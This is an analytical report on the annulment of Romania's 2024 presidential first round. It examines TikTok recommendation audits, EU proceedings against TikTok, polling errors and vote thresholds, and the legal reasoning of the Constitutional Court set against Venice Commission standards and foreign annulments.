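Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their own party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. The gap appeared in all three states and came mainly from videos attacking the other party. It remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and follower numbers.

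| Audit | Accounts | Viewing | Main result on TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Witness, May 2025 re-run | 3 to 9 in each of its studies | 10 to 20 minutes a session | Up to three times more far-right than other political content |
| Ștefănescu, May 2025 re-run | 3 adults and 1 minor | 30 minutes a day for 21 days | Near-equal exposure for the two finalists' own accounts; heavy political content for the minor |
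| Ibrahim and colleagues, US 2024 | 323 runs | Up to 1,200 recommended videos in each run | Republican accounts got about 11.8% more content matching their party |

The American study gives both sides the same treatment and compares the results, which avoids much of the argument about what a balanced feed would be. But it does not prove that TikTok prefers Republicans. The researchers could control only for public numbers, and TikTok also ranks videos by how long people watch them, which outsiders cannot see. If viewers watched Republican videos for longer, ordinary ranking could produce the same gap.

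### What the audits cannot show about real users

None of these audits covered the feed during Georgescu's rise. According to TikTok, Global Witness ran its tests in Romania, Germany and Poland between December 2024 and June 2025, so even the earliest came after the first round. By then Georgescu was the most talked-about person in the country, and TikTok would probably have shown a new account a lot of him whatever had happened in November. Researchers cannot repeat the test for an earlier date, because the recommendations depended on the videos and user reactions at the time.

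Test accounts also differ from real users' accounts, because a new account shows roughly what TikTok offers someone it knows almost nothing about, while many of Romania's nine million users had months or years of viewing history. A pensioner who watches cooking videos may never have seen Georgescu, while a student who watches martial arts may have seen him every evening. Researchers cannot tell from four phones how many Romanians were like the student. They could learn more from *data donation*, in which users download their own data from TikTok and share it. Data from a large, representative group of donors would show how often real people saw Georgescu, though not why TikTok had chosen his videos.

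*The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), published by EPDE, a network of European election observers, argues that political advertising continues on TikTok despite the platform's ban, and that the ban has made undeclared advertising normal. An auditor counting videos that praise a candidate usually cannot tell which ones were paid for.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok

The Commission can demand internal records that researchers cannot see. Its 5 December 2024 order to preserve data applies to national elections between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025, according to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*. That period includes the first round but not the re-run.

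On 17 December the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok, which it suspects of failing to properly assess and reduce risks to elections, notably in Romania (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The case concerns TikTok's recommendation systems, especially the risk that coordinated fake accounts or automated tools might exploit them, and the company's policies on political advertising and paid political content (SCL, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024).

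The Commission is examining how TikTok managed risks, which is a narrower question than whether its algorithm helped Georgescu win. It could find that TikTok was careless without showing that the manipulation worked, or clear the company for taking reasonable precautions even though someone manipulated the feed.

Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, saw enforcement in the case moving at two speeds, with a slow, methodical analysis of risks and a fast political response to a crisis. The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data and opened the case within four weeks of the vote, but the case was still open in October 2026. EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (February 2026) noted that the preliminary conclusions the Commission had published about TikTok by then did not deal with elections.

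On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced another preliminary finding, this time against the For You feed itself. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps offering a user more of the same harmful material. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of such material, and mentions the effect on the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. The same loop would also work for political videos, since the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. But the announcement contains no finding about elections, and the finding it does contain is not final.

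### What TikTok holds and what researchers can request

TikTok must have much of the evidence that outsiders lack. To rank videos as it describes, it has to record what each user watched, finished, skipped and liked. It also infers users' age range, gender and interests, according to its privacy policy. *The Great Data Standoff* notes that the policy lists specific data as examples, using phrases like "such as", so outsiders can't compile a complete list.

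Article 40 of the DSA allows approved researchers to request internal data from very large platforms. A researcher applies to the national regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for TikTok is Ireland. The Irish regulator decides on the final request and sends it to the company. TikTok can provide the data or ask for changes, and the two sides may enter mediation before researchers get access. Because many large platforms are based in Ireland or the Netherlands, the regulators there could face more applications than they can handle.

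Applicants must show that their project would help people understand or reduce a *systemic risk* in the EU, such as harm to elections. They must also explain why they cannot use data already available elsewhere. The hardest condition is specifying the data they want, because they do not know what the platform stores. The study's title refers to this problem, in which TikTok can expect a precise request that the researcher cannot write without TikTok's help.

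For Romania, a useful request would cover every video promoting Georgescu or one of his main rivals in the weeks before 24 November 2024. It would ask how often each video appeared in the For You feed each day, what scores the system gave it, how many early reactions came from accounts that TikTok later banned, and whether any rule or label limited its reach. Researchers could then test the three explanations against one another:

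- If Georgescu's scores fell sharply once researchers removed the banned accounts' reactions, that would support the claim of manipulation.
- If the scores barely changed and real viewers watched his videos to the end, that would point to genuine interest.
- If his videos appeared more often than rivals' videos with similar scores, or escaped restrictions that applied to theirs, that would be evidence of special treatment.

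Even removing the fake reactions would give only an approximate answer, since many genuine reactions came from people who saw Georgescu because earlier fake ones had put him in their feeds.

TikTok also says it will let invited experts examine its source code at a centre in Los Angeles. The code could show how the software combines its signals, but the rankings come from machine-learning models, which depend on the data they have processed. An examiner would need the preserved records, and ideally the models as they stood in November 2024, to find out what Romanians saw and why.

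## Whether the campaign changed the result

TikTok's records could show how often Romanians saw videos of Georgescu, but not whether the videos changed their votes. The Presidency nevertheless considers the campaign's effect evident from how quickly he rose.

Georgescu's rise was extraordinary. An AtlasIntel poll of 1,692 people from 20 to 22 November 2024 put him at 8.1%, and two days later he won 22.94% of the vote. Mediafax reports that the Presidency measures the rise from 3% two weeks before the vote. Three polls taken at about that time, however, had him between 4.9% and 5.8%.

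Munger (2024), in *TikTok in Romania*, described the same gap as an "unimaginably large polling error". Both readings may be partly right, because the gap between a poll and a vote includes both what the poll missed and what changed afterwards. The hidden campaign's effect is only the difference between the votes Georgescu got and the votes he would have got from his own videos and real supporters, without bought comments or secretly paid influencers.

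### Why the polls missed him

Chance in the selection of respondents cannot explain the miss. If AtlasIntel had drawn a random sample of that size, its figure for Georgescu would normally have fallen within about 1.3 points of his real support. But pollsters do not reach a random sample, and some of the people they reach do not say how they will vote.

Some of Georgescu's supporters seem to have kept quiet about their choice even after voting. The exit poll, which surveyed people who had already voted, gave him 16%. It left out Romanians abroad, who cast 821,000 votes and gave him about 40% of them, according to *Călin Georgescu's unexpected rise changes Romanian politics* (Pop-Eleches, 2024). Without those votes, he had roughly 21.3% inside Romania, so the exit poll missed about five points, or a quarter of his domestic support.

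In *Doar un grafic să-ți mai spun*, a collection of his analyses of Romanian polls, the sociologist Mircea Comșa (2025) compared the surveys taken on election day. All of them underestimated Georgescu and overestimated Ciolacu. Exit polls, in which voters answer an interviewer face to face, had larger errors than telephone polls. One exit pollster had picked polling stations whose combined result closely matched the national one, so the choice of stations probably did not cause its error. Comșa thinks some of Georgescu's voters refused to take part, some would not name their candidate, and others named someone else.

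If the last polls before the vote missed the same quarter of his supporters, they understated him by about three points. Verifield, which polled for Lasconi's party, had him at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November, or about 14% after this correction. AtlasIntel had him at 8.1%, or about 11% corrected. He would still have gained roughly seven to ten points inside Romania in the last few days. The correction is rough, since people may answer an online questionnaire more frankly than an exit poll.

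Enough voters were still undecided to make such a gain possible. Comșa estimates that about 15% of Romanian voters normally decide in the last week, and two days before this election he put the share still deciding at about 20%. If Georgescu had the support of 14% of the other voters, he needed about half of the late deciders to reach 21.3%. That is a remarkable share in a crowded race, so something drew them to him in particular, but the hidden campaign was not the only possible cause.

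Diana Șoșoacă's voters had been looking for a candidate since the Court excluded her in October. Comșa estimates that Simion gained about five points straight after that and kept about three. He suspects that some of her supporters later moved to Georgescu, "with or without help". This fits Simion's figures, which were 19% in the last Verifield poll and 13.9% in the election. But the telephone polls on election day also overstated Simion's support, so some people may have given his name to hide a vote for Georgescu.

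The authorities may have helped Georgescu too. Pop-Eleches argues that when the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of his unmarked videos in the last days of the campaign, it did little to limit his reach but let him present himself as a victim of the "deep state". Monitoring data in Informat.ro's *Digital Duel by NewsVibe. Top 5 prezidențiabili în spațiul online* show a clear jump in his visibility during the dispute. Pop-Eleches also mentions Orthodox priests who reportedly promoted him, and photographs of ballots marked for Georgescu that people posted on TikTok once voting had begun abroad. The photographs may have persuaded protest voters that he was the candidate with a real chance.

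All this happened within days, and pollsters could barely keep up. On 22 November Comșa published a forecast that showed Ciolacu almost certainly finishing first and Georgescu fifth. The next day he published a chart of Georgescu's rise and wrote that it might be the key to the election.

### How many votes would have kept him out

Georgescu would have missed the run-off only by falling to third place. Ciolacu, who did finish third, had 350,641 fewer votes.

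Whether the campaign put Georgescu in the run-off depends on how many votes it brought him and what those voters would otherwise have done. If they would have stayed at home, it had to bring him at least 350,642 votes, or 16.5% of his total. If half would have voted for Lasconi and half for Ciolacu, about 233,800 would have been enough, because every thousand votes Georgescu lost would have given Ciolacu 500 and closed the gap between them by 1,500.

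| What these voters would have done without the campaign | Votes he had to lose to miss the run-off | Share of his votes |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at home | 350,642 | 16.5% |
| Split evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu | 233,761 | 11.0% |
| All voted for Ciolacu | 347,902 | 16.4% |
| All voted for Simion | 350,642 | 16.5% |

Georgescu would have had to lose almost as many votes to miss the runoff even if all of them had gone to Ciolacu. Ciolacu would soon have overtaken Lasconi, and Georgescu would then have had to fall below her instead.

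Simion was probably the most realistic alternative for many of these voters, since he competed for the same nationalist electorate. If just over 350,000 of Georgescu's voters had chosen him, the run-off would have been between Lasconi and Ciolacu. If about 488,400 of them, or 23%, had done so, Simion would have overtaken Ciolacu and faced Lasconi. A nationalist could therefore still have reached the run-off without the hidden campaign, as one did in the re-run.

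A much smaller shift could have changed Georgescu's opponent. Only 2,740 votes separated Lasconi from Ciolacu, so Ciolacu would have qualified if 2,741 of Georgescu's voters, about one in 770, had chosen him. His own party may have lost him more votes than that. Comșa reports that two leading Social Democrats publicly acknowledged a tactic of steering some of the party's votes to Simion, presumably to give Ciolacu an easier opponent. Comșa estimates that about 140,000 people who voted for the party in the parliamentary election had chosen Simion for president, and 118,000 had chosen Georgescu. He cannot tell how many followed instructions and how many preferred another candidate.

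The thresholds for keeping Georgescu out of the runoff are between 2.5% and 3.8% of all votes cast. If the hidden campaign had its whole effect in the last few days, it would have had to cause between a quarter and a half of his late rise to reach them. That is plausible, but the arithmetic shows only how large the effect had to be.

### Who voted for Georgescu

Pop-Eleches, a political scientist at Princeton, surveyed 2,100 Romanians online from 15 to 21 November and weighted the answers because young, urban and educated people tend to be overrepresented in such surveys. Georgescu's supporters were more willing than others to see Ukraine give up territory and less attached to the EU, NATO and democracy. They were not noticeably more conservative on social questions, despite his religious language. Both his supporters and Lasconi's were unusually dissatisfied with the economy, the state of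 democracy and the fight against corruption, though the two groups disagreed about almost everything else and his supporters were angrier.

The survey ended before the first round, so neither Georgescu's sudden fame nor the annulment could have influenced the answers. But if Georgescu did about as well in it as in other polls that week, it included only about 130 to 220 of his supporters. These people had already chosen him, so they did not include the late deciders who carried him to first place.

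Comșa used the official results to compare how people voted for president and, a week later, for parliament in every polling station, including those abroad. If Georgescu did well wherever a certain party did well, that party's voters probably supported him. This method, known as *ecological inference*, doesn't rely on people saying truthfully how they voted. But it infers individual votes from polling station totals, so it can be wrong when places differ in other ways that affect the vote.

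On his estimates, about three-quarters of Georgescu's votes came from people who went on to support one of three nationalist parties: 614,000 from AUR, 499,000 from the Party of Young People (POT) and 463,000 from Șoșoacă's party, SOS. Only about a tenth came from voters of the two governing parties. This suggests that he drew mostly on nationalist voters and won over few government supporters. However, the parliamentary vote took place after the first round of the presidential election, so some people may have chosen POT, which had endorsed him, because they had just discovered Georgescu.

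Georgescu's support also varied by age. The sociologist Remus Ștefureac, quoted by RFE/RL, put it at 31% among voters aged 18 to 24 and 8% among those over 65. Young people are the heaviest users of TikTok in most countries, so the app may help explain this gap. But young voters were abandoning the governing parties for both the progressive and the nationalist camps. An exit poll cited by the Romanian news site PressOne found that fewer than 10% of the youngest voters chose the Social Democrats or the National Liberals, while almost 80% voted for one of those two camps. TikTok could have determined which outsider they chose without being the reason they wanted one.

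The closest thing to an estimate of TikTok's role comes from a telephone survey in December 2024, after the annulment, in which the polling institute IRES asked 964 people how they would have voted in the cancelled run-off. Comșa used a statistical model to compare people with similar education, age and several political attitudes, and found that TikTok users were more likely than non-users to choose Georgescu.

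This does not show that TikTok won him their votes. People who already liked Georgescu had a reason to install the app, and many others became curious about it after the first round. The question was also about the run-off against Lasconi, so the answers include people who had voted for someone else in November. TikTok use was not among Comșa's four main predictors, which were education, views on whether the country had got better or worse over the past year, opinions of the communist period, and attachment to democracy.

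Voters' own accounts are also weak evidence of whether the campaign swayed them. Carmen Ioan, who worked in a Bucharest flower shop, told Ozerkan (2024) that TikTok had not influenced her in any way and that she had chosen Georgescu because he was a family man. She may be right, but people who learn about a candidate from scattered clips and conversations often cannot say where an impression came from.

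Most Romanians who heard of Georgescu before the vote probably did so online. EDMO's *Report on Romanian elections* (2024) describes social media as Romanians' preferred source of political information and notes that the mainstream candidates had concentrated their spending on Facebook and Instagram advertisements. According to the Reuters Institute, television stations charged candidates up to €200,000 for programmes made by the stations' own journalists, and Georgescu won with very little exposure in such media.

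Georgescu's support also survived the publicity about how his campaign had worked. In CURS's *Prezentare Exit poll 1 decembrie 2024* (2024), a survey of 24,629 people leaving the polls in the parliamentary election, 57.8% of those who named a candidate for the run-off chose him. (CURS reports that 71% named a candidate and 39% were undecided or would not vote, which cannot both be true.) In CURS's *Omnibus ianuarie 2025* (2025), after the files and the annulment, 37% said they would vote for him in a new first round, and 67% thought the country was heading in the wrong direction.

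If hidden advertising had tricked people into supporting Georgescu, some of them might have abandoned him once they learned about it. But they may not have believed the accusations, and anger at the annulment may have attracted new supporters, hiding any losses.

### What campaigns usually achieve

Most experiments have found that political campaigning changes very few votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 American field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters, through methods such as mail or doorstep visits, and left others alone. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

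Political advertisements also have little effect on vote choice. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements on about 34,000 Americans and found that seeing one changed vote choice by less than a percentage point on average.

Foreign influence operations may achieve even less. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers with the posts from Russian accounts that could have appeared in each person's Twitter feed during the 2016 American election. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it reached committed Republicans. They found no link between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

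Taken at face value, these results make it unlikely that the hidden campaign put Georgescu in the run-off. An effect of one percentage point across the whole electorate would have amounted to about 92,000 votes in Romania. That is far more than the margin between Lasconi and Ciolacu, but well short of the 233,761 needed to keep Georgescu out.

But American general elections are a poor guide to Georgescu's case. Nearly all the voters in them know the two main candidates and already favor a party, so one more message adds little. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigning could persuade people in primaries and referendums, where party labels do not guide the choice. A Romanian first round resembles a primary in that several candidates compete for similar voters. Switching from Simion to Georgescu requires a much smaller change of mind than switching from Ciolacu to Georgescu.

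An unknown candidate can also gain votes without changing anyone's opinions, because more people hear of him. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quarter of voters would like Georgescu if they knew him. If 10% of voters have heard of him, he can expect about 2.5% of the vote. If a campaign raises that to 80%, he can expect 20%, even if nobody's views on Russia or the economy have changed. The same campaign would do nothing for a prime minister whom everybody already knows. A campaign can therefore have a large effect on an obscure candidate even if campaigns have small effects on famous ones.

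In this example, voters would genuinely like Georgescu, but he would still owe most of his votes to whoever made him known, so both sides can point to real evidence. The Loop's *How Călin Georgescu's TikTok tactics rewired Romanian politics* adds that appearing popular may have gradually won him real supporters, since his growing visibility made him look legitimate.

His rivals made this easier by ignoring him. Campaigns for well-known candidates partly cancel each other out, but few opponents attacked a candidate polling at 5%, and he took no part in the debates where they might have done so. Many voters may have known him only from clips chosen to flatter him. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that TikTok's algorithm influences what users watch far more than other social media algorithms do, which limits how far the Twitter findings apply to Romania.

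But publicity alone is not enough. The National Liberals reportedly paid for influencers of their own and spent heavily on other media, yet Ciucă finished with 8.8%. Hidden promotion could make Georgescu known, but it worked on voters already looking for someone like him.

### What data could settle the question

Companies that surveyed Romanians in the last week could publish their individual answers with the date of each interview. This would show whether Georgescu's support was climbing before the order to remove his videos or jumped after it. Comșa complains that Romanian companies almost never release such data, and that several of the most experienced ones had published no poll from the final week when he made his last forecast. If they did conduct polls that week, the results would still be useful.

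To measure TikTok's effect, researchers would need to know what people saw as well as how they voted. TikTok could supply daily counts of how often its users in each town saw Georgescu before the vote, without identifying anyone. Researchers could then compare these counts with local polling station results.

Comparing towns' exposure to Georgescu's videos with their votes would mislead, because the feed shows people what they like. Towns with many potential Georgescu voters would see more of him even if the videos persuaded nobody. Researchers would have to find differences in exposure unrelated to local opinion. Bursts of bought comments could have created such differences. If a batch of fake accounts lifted one clip into the feed on a Thursday evening, people who happened to be online then would have seen more of Georgescu than similar people who opened the app on Friday morning.

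Another comparison is possible because TikTok blocked the unmarked posts for users in Romania, while Romanians abroad could presumably still see them. If Georgescu's support grew faster abroad than at home after the block, the posts may have influenced voters. But the dispute over the removal order reached both groups at the same time, and Romanians abroad had long differed from those at home.

The best design would have followed the same people through the campaign, asking how they meant to vote and collecting their viewing histories with their consent. Pop-Eleches recorded his respondents' preferences just before the surge, so they could still provide a start. If they agreed to a second interview and could still download their TikTok data from 2024, researchers could see what those who switched to Georgescu had watched. After two years, though, some will have forgotten or reinterpreted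 their reasons, and the sample of 2,100 is too small. To detect an effect of 2.5 points, researchers would need around 3,000 voters who had seen the promotion and 3,000 similar voters who had not.

Researchers could also show volunteers an unfamiliar candidate's videos with either real or bought comments, then ask whom they would vote for. This would test whether fake enthusiasm sways people who know nothing about a candidate. It could not show how many Romanians were swayed in November 2024, because that depends on records TikTok still holds and on secret votes.

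## Whether the court was right to annul the vote

Nobody knows how many votes the hidden campaign moved, and the judges who annulled the election did not try to estimate the number. They may not have needed to, since courts in other countries have annulled elections without proving that the wrong candidate won. But those courts heard both sides first and explained why the result was in doubt. The Romanian judges had evidence of serious breaches of campaign law and a broadly worded constitutional power to act on it. They used that power within a day, without hearing from anyone, and left much of their reasoning unstated.

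### What the judges wrote

The Constitutional Court of Romania opened a case and decided it on the same day in Ruling 32. The ten-page text does not name Georgescu, TikTok or Russia. The judges refer to "one candidate" and to social media platforms, and the only sum of money they mention is the zero lei that candidate declared.

The judges started from the Court's power under Article 146(f) to oversee presidential elections. They wrote that this power must not be read narrowly, because it is part of the Court's wider duty to uphold the constitution. They reasoned that since Article 2 requires fair elections, the state must also protect voters from undue influence while they decide how to vote.

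The judges then wrote that an aggressive campaign had misinformed voters by getting around electoral law and abusing the platforms' algorithms. The platforms had also given the candidate preferential treatment, they said, and his exposure had reduced his rivals' exposure in direct proportion. Material promoting him had lacked the marks the law requires, which in their view made the manipulation more obvious. His declaration of zero spending contradicted the notes from the interior ministry and the SRI, and the judges added that everybody knows campaigns are expensive.

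The judges mentioned artificial intelligence several times, usually together with "digital technologies". They wrote that candidates, parties and supporters must use both transparently. According to the notes, this campaign had not. The judges did not identify any AI tool or AI-made video. They may have meant recommendation algorithms, which use machine learning, but they did not say so. For general principles they relied partly on a declaration about AI in elections that the Council of Europe's constitutional advisers had adopted the same day. They also quoted the preamble of an EU regulation on political advertising, which did not fully apply until October 2025, as the comparative lawyer Sabrina Ragone (2026) notes in *Preliminary Observations on the Romanian Constitutional Court’s Annulment of the First Round*.

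All the evidence about the campaign comes from the declassified files. In paragraph 11 the judges list the main irregularities as things the notes alleged, but in paragraph 14 they state them as facts. The paragraphs in between discuss voters' rights and do not explain why the judges believed the notes. In one place the judges went further than the notes had shown, writing of "the candidate who manipulated digital technologies". The SRI had described a network, influencers and a donor, and nobody has since proved that Georgescu directed them.

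The judges did not cite the Central Electoral Bureau's removal order of 20 November, which would have strengthened part of their case. The order showed that a competent authority had publicly found a breach of the labelling rules before anybody voted. The judges gave their findings on labels, money and algorithms the same weight, although the findings on labels and money were much better supported.

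### The Venice Commission's tests

Seven weeks later, the same constitutional advisers published the most detailed European guidance on such decisions, the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The commission is made up of independent lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The president of the Council's parliamentary assembly had asked when a constitutional court may invalidate an election, in light of the Romanian case. The advisers answered that general question but declined to judge the Romanian ruling. The full commission endorsed the report in March 2025.

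Its main tests are:

- Annulment is a last resort, and a court may use it only if irregularities may have affected the outcome.
- If courts may annul an election on their own initiative at all, the law should regulate that power clearly and limit it to exceptional circumstances.
- The people affected must have a chance to submit their views and evidence.
- The decision must state the violations and the evidence precisely, and it must not rest "solely on classified intelligence".

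In *Venice Commission*, the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH concluded from the report that the annulment had violated several democratic standards. This is the group's interpretation, but the tests are specific enough for anyone to apply.

### The validation four days earlier

The Court had validated the first round on 2 December after a recount. According to JURIST's *Romania court validates first round of presidential election* (2024), the candidate Cristian Terheș prompted the recount by complaining that Lasconi's party kept campaigning after the legal deadline. Recounting the ballots could not show whether that was true. The judges found no fraud and rejected his complaint as unfounded.

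Article 52 of the presidential election law sets the usual test for annulment. The Court annuls an election if fraud in the voting or the count could have changed who won or which candidates reached the run-off. It must then order a repeat of that round on the second Sunday after the annulment. Only parties, candidates and similar competitors may request an annulment, and they must do so within three days of the vote and attach evidence.

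The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.38 din 9 mai 2025* (2025), known as Ruling 38, defines fraud, as the court's earlier cases did, as any illegal act before, during or after the vote that distorts the will of the voters and gives someone extra votes. This definition is broader than ballot stuffing and could include hidden campaign money, which gave the judges a reason to ask for the defence council's documents before they validated the result.

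The two decisions may be compatible, because the judges checked ballots in the first and judged the campaign in the second, and the files became public in between. The Venice Commission accepts that courts need some way to consider late evidence, but holds that they should reopen a final decision only for convincing reasons. In Ruling 32 the judges gave no reasons for setting aside their earlier decision, and they mentioned neither the validation nor Article 52.

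### Acting without a complaint

The Romanian Constitutional Court had read its own powers broadly before December 2024. In a 2019 decision that Ragone discusses, it held that Article 146(f) covers more than the situations listed in ordinary law, and that it has an implicit part that applies when the people concerned have no other remedy. Until Ruling 32, though, lawyers had understood that the Court, like most courts, still needed a request or a specific procedure before it could step in.

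The Venice Commission sees two problems with courts annulling elections on their own initiative. Courts rarely need to, because losing candidates have a strong incentive to complain. And if judges can start a case at any time, the deadlines that bind everyone else lose much of their purpose.

The second problem arose in Romania within days. In November, two candidates had asked the Court to annul the first round, alleging between them that campaign finance rules had been broken and voters deceived. The Court rejected Sebastian-Constantin Popescu's request because it was filed late (G4Media's *Romania's Constitutional Court calls for recount in presidential election* (2024)). Eight days later, the Court took up the issue of undeclared campaign money on its own initiative, and no deadline applied.

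A good reply is that the files came out on 4 December, about a week after the deadline for complaints, so no candidate could have used them. If the Court could never act on late evidence, a campaign would only need to hide its money until the deadline passed. The implicit power of 2019 might fill this kind of gap. Selejan-Gutan also argued in Verfassungsblog that significant gaps in Romanian law made the Court's interpretation particularly necessary.

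The judges therefore arguably had the power to annul the vote, but no clear rule supported it. They could have heard the complaints earlier instead of postponing them until after the run-off, which would at least have given the case a complainant and arguments to answer.

### No hearing, and notes from the intelligence services

The judges did not invite Georgescu to respond before they cancelled his candidacy. They did not hear Lasconi either, although the files contained no accusations against her.

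Romanian law is partly responsible for the limited outside participation. According to Ruling 38, the Court decides even ordinary annulment requests from the documents, without notifying the parties, although a prosecutor takes part. Ruling 32, which annulled the election, does not mention a prosecutor, so the annulment seems to have involved fewer outsiders than a routine request would.

The Venice Commission holds that some form of hearing or consultation is necessary even when a court acts on its own initiative, and that vaguer laws call for stronger procedural safeguards. The Romanian judges relied on a very general clause and offered almost no safeguards.

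A short written procedure could have been useful. Georgescu would have had to say who made his videos and whether he knew the donor. The SRI could have explained how it had counted 25,000 accounts. TikTok could have told the judges that it had no evidence of such a network, as it told the European Commission a day after the ruling. These answers might not have changed the judges' minds, but the judges would have had to address them in writing.

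The notes were no longer secret when the Court used them, which answers part of the objection. But the data behind them remained with the services, so neither the judges nor the public could check the conclusions. The Venice Commission restricts the use of classified intelligence because a court's decision has to be transparent and verifiable, and publishing a summary does little to make it verifiable.

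The question of evidence came up again in May 2025, when Popescu asked the Court to annul the first round of the re-run. Among other things, he alleged that fake accounts had flooded TikTok with comments to make certain candidates look popular. In Ruling 38 the judges replied that he had offered only assertions and personal opinions, and they cited Ruling 32 as a contrasting case. It was reasonable to ask him for proof, but a candidate can't see who runs thousands of accounts, while an intelligence service may be able to. If only official notes count as evidence of online manipulation, the services that write them and the president who publishes them largely control which elections the Court can examine.

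### Whether a serious distortion is enough

The Presidency's answer to the objection about proof, which Rachieru reported, is that the Court only had to find a significant distortion. Legal systems differ on this point, and Ragone distinguishes three approaches to annulment. Under a *prescriptive* approach, certain breaches are enough whatever their effect. Under an *outcome-determinative* approach, someone must show that the breaches materially affected the result. An *intermediate* approach allows annulment for very serious breaches even without conclusive proof of an effect. The Presidency is defending an intermediate approach, while Article 52 makes the effect on the outcome decisive.

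The Venice Commission agrees with the Presidency on measurement. It says that demanding proof of a changed result would set "too high a hurdle" and that the effect of campaign violations is especially hard to measure. But it says the irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, and a court that acts on its own initiative must explain why it is convinced that they may have affected the outcome. The Commission's report also lists Romania among the countries whose law appears to require that an effect be more likely than not.

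The Presidency is therefore right that the judges did not have to count votes, but wrong to suggest that a distorted campaign is enough on its own to justify annulment. The judges wrote in Ruling 32 that the campaign had distorted the voters' will, but they did not discuss margins or say that the order of the candidates might have been different.

The Presidency fills this gap by pointing to Georgescu's late jump, but hidden supporters and late deciders could account for much of it. The judges could have made a better argument from the official count in a single paragraph. Under Article 52, it matters who reaches the run-off as well as who comes first, and Lasconi's lead over Ciolacu was so small that a tiny share of Georgescu's votes could have reversed it. The small margin does not prove that the hidden campaign changed who reached the run-off, since the campaign may have taken votes from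 Lasconi too, but it is a concrete reason to doubt the result.

The judges could also have argued that the law failed to regulate important aspects of campaigning, which the Venice Commission accepts as a ground for a constitutional court to annul an election. Two years later the Presidency admitted that Romanian law had been unprepared for the situation. A ruling on that ground would have placed more of the blame on the state and less on a candidate whom the judges had not heard.

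If distortion alone were enough to annul a vote, it would be hard to say which elections are safe. In its final report on the re-run, ODIHR (2025) criticised weak oversight of the campaign and raised concerns about candidates' widespread use of inauthentic behaviour online, but the Court did not annul that vote. When Popescu complained that someone had diverted Lasconi's campaign to benefit Nicușor Dan, the judges again used the test that the Presidency considers unnecessary, five months after Ruling 32. They asked whether the events could have changed who won, and found that they could not.

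### Georgescu's case in Strasbourg

Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights on 16 December 2024. He argued that the annulment rested on unsubstantiated accusations, violated his right to free elections and left him without a chance to defend himself. In February 2025, three judges unanimously declared the application inadmissible (*Călin Georgescu against Romania*, 2025).

The European Court of Human Rights never decided whether the annulment was justified. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees free elections for "the choice of legislature", and the Romanian president is not part of the legislature. The president cannot propose ordinary laws, and can send a law back to parliament only once before having to sign it. Georgescu could not rely on the Convention's fair trial rules either, because they cover civil rights and criminal charges, and the judges classed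 the right to stand for president as a political right. He had also complained about his freedom of expression and association, but gave no arguments for those claims.

The decision therefore does not endorse Ruling 32. It does mean that a presidential candidate in Romania has little protection from the European Court of Human Rights if the Constitutional Court cancels an election unfairly, which makes the Constitutional Court's own procedure more important.

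### Annulments in other countries

Simina Tănăsescu, who signed Ruling 32 as a judge and now presides over the Court, defended it at an international conference on 6 November 2026. She said it was not the only annulment in Europe (Agerpres' *Simina Tănăsescu spune că hotărârea CCR de anulare a alegerilor* (2026)). President Dan told the same conference that the legitimacy of elections now depends not only on an honest count but also on how citizens get information and form their opinions (Europa FM's *Președinta CCR* (2026)).

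Tănăsescu is right that other courts have annulled national votes, in Europe and elsewhere. The table compares four of those cases with hers.

| Vote | What the judges found | Test they applied | Hearing and timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2004 run-off | Widespread fraud | Whether anyone could still establish what voters had chosen | Both sides heard; ruling 12 days after the vote | Repeat of the run-off |
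| Austria, 2016 run-off | Officials mishandled postal votes and released results early | Whether the breaches could have affected the result | Witnesses heard; 40 days | Repeat of the run-off |
| Kenya, 2017 | The electoral commission did not transmit and verify results as the law required | Whether the breaches had destroyed the integrity of the election | Both sides heard; 24 days | New election |
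| Malawi, 2019 | Altered tally sheets, some with correction fluid | Whether irregularities were serious and widespread enough to undermine the election | Months of testimony; over eight months | New election |
| Romania, 2024 | Manipulated algorithms, unlabelled advertising and undeclared money, according to intelligence notes | Whether the process had been free and fair | Nobody heard; 12 days | New election, including new candidacies |

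The Austrian test was lenient. The judges found no evidence of intentional fraud, but the test required only that officials had broken rules meant to prevent manipulation and that the breaches could have affected the result. Officials had mishandled about 78,000 postal votes, and the winner's lead was about 31,000. The Romanian judges could not make a similar comparison because they had no figure for the votes that hidden promotion had affected.

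Kenya's ruling comes closest to the Presidency's argument. The majority of its Supreme Court held that breaches of constitutional principles could be grave enough to annul an election, even without proof that they had changed the result. However, the judges had the electoral commission's own forms to examine, and the commission had not fully complied with their order to open its computer servers for inspection. They heard the case within the two weeks that the Kenyan constitution allows. Ukraine's judges also held open hearings, and they ruled as quickly after the vote as the Romanian Court did.

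In all four foreign cases, the main irregularities concerned what officials did with votes and results, which judges can check against documents. The Venice Commission noted that the Romanian case was different because the fault lay mainly in the campaign. Judges can still review a campaign, since secret money can make a contest unfair without anyone tampering with ballots. But Tănăsescu cannot rely on these precedents for the hardest part of her case, the link between online promotion and the result.

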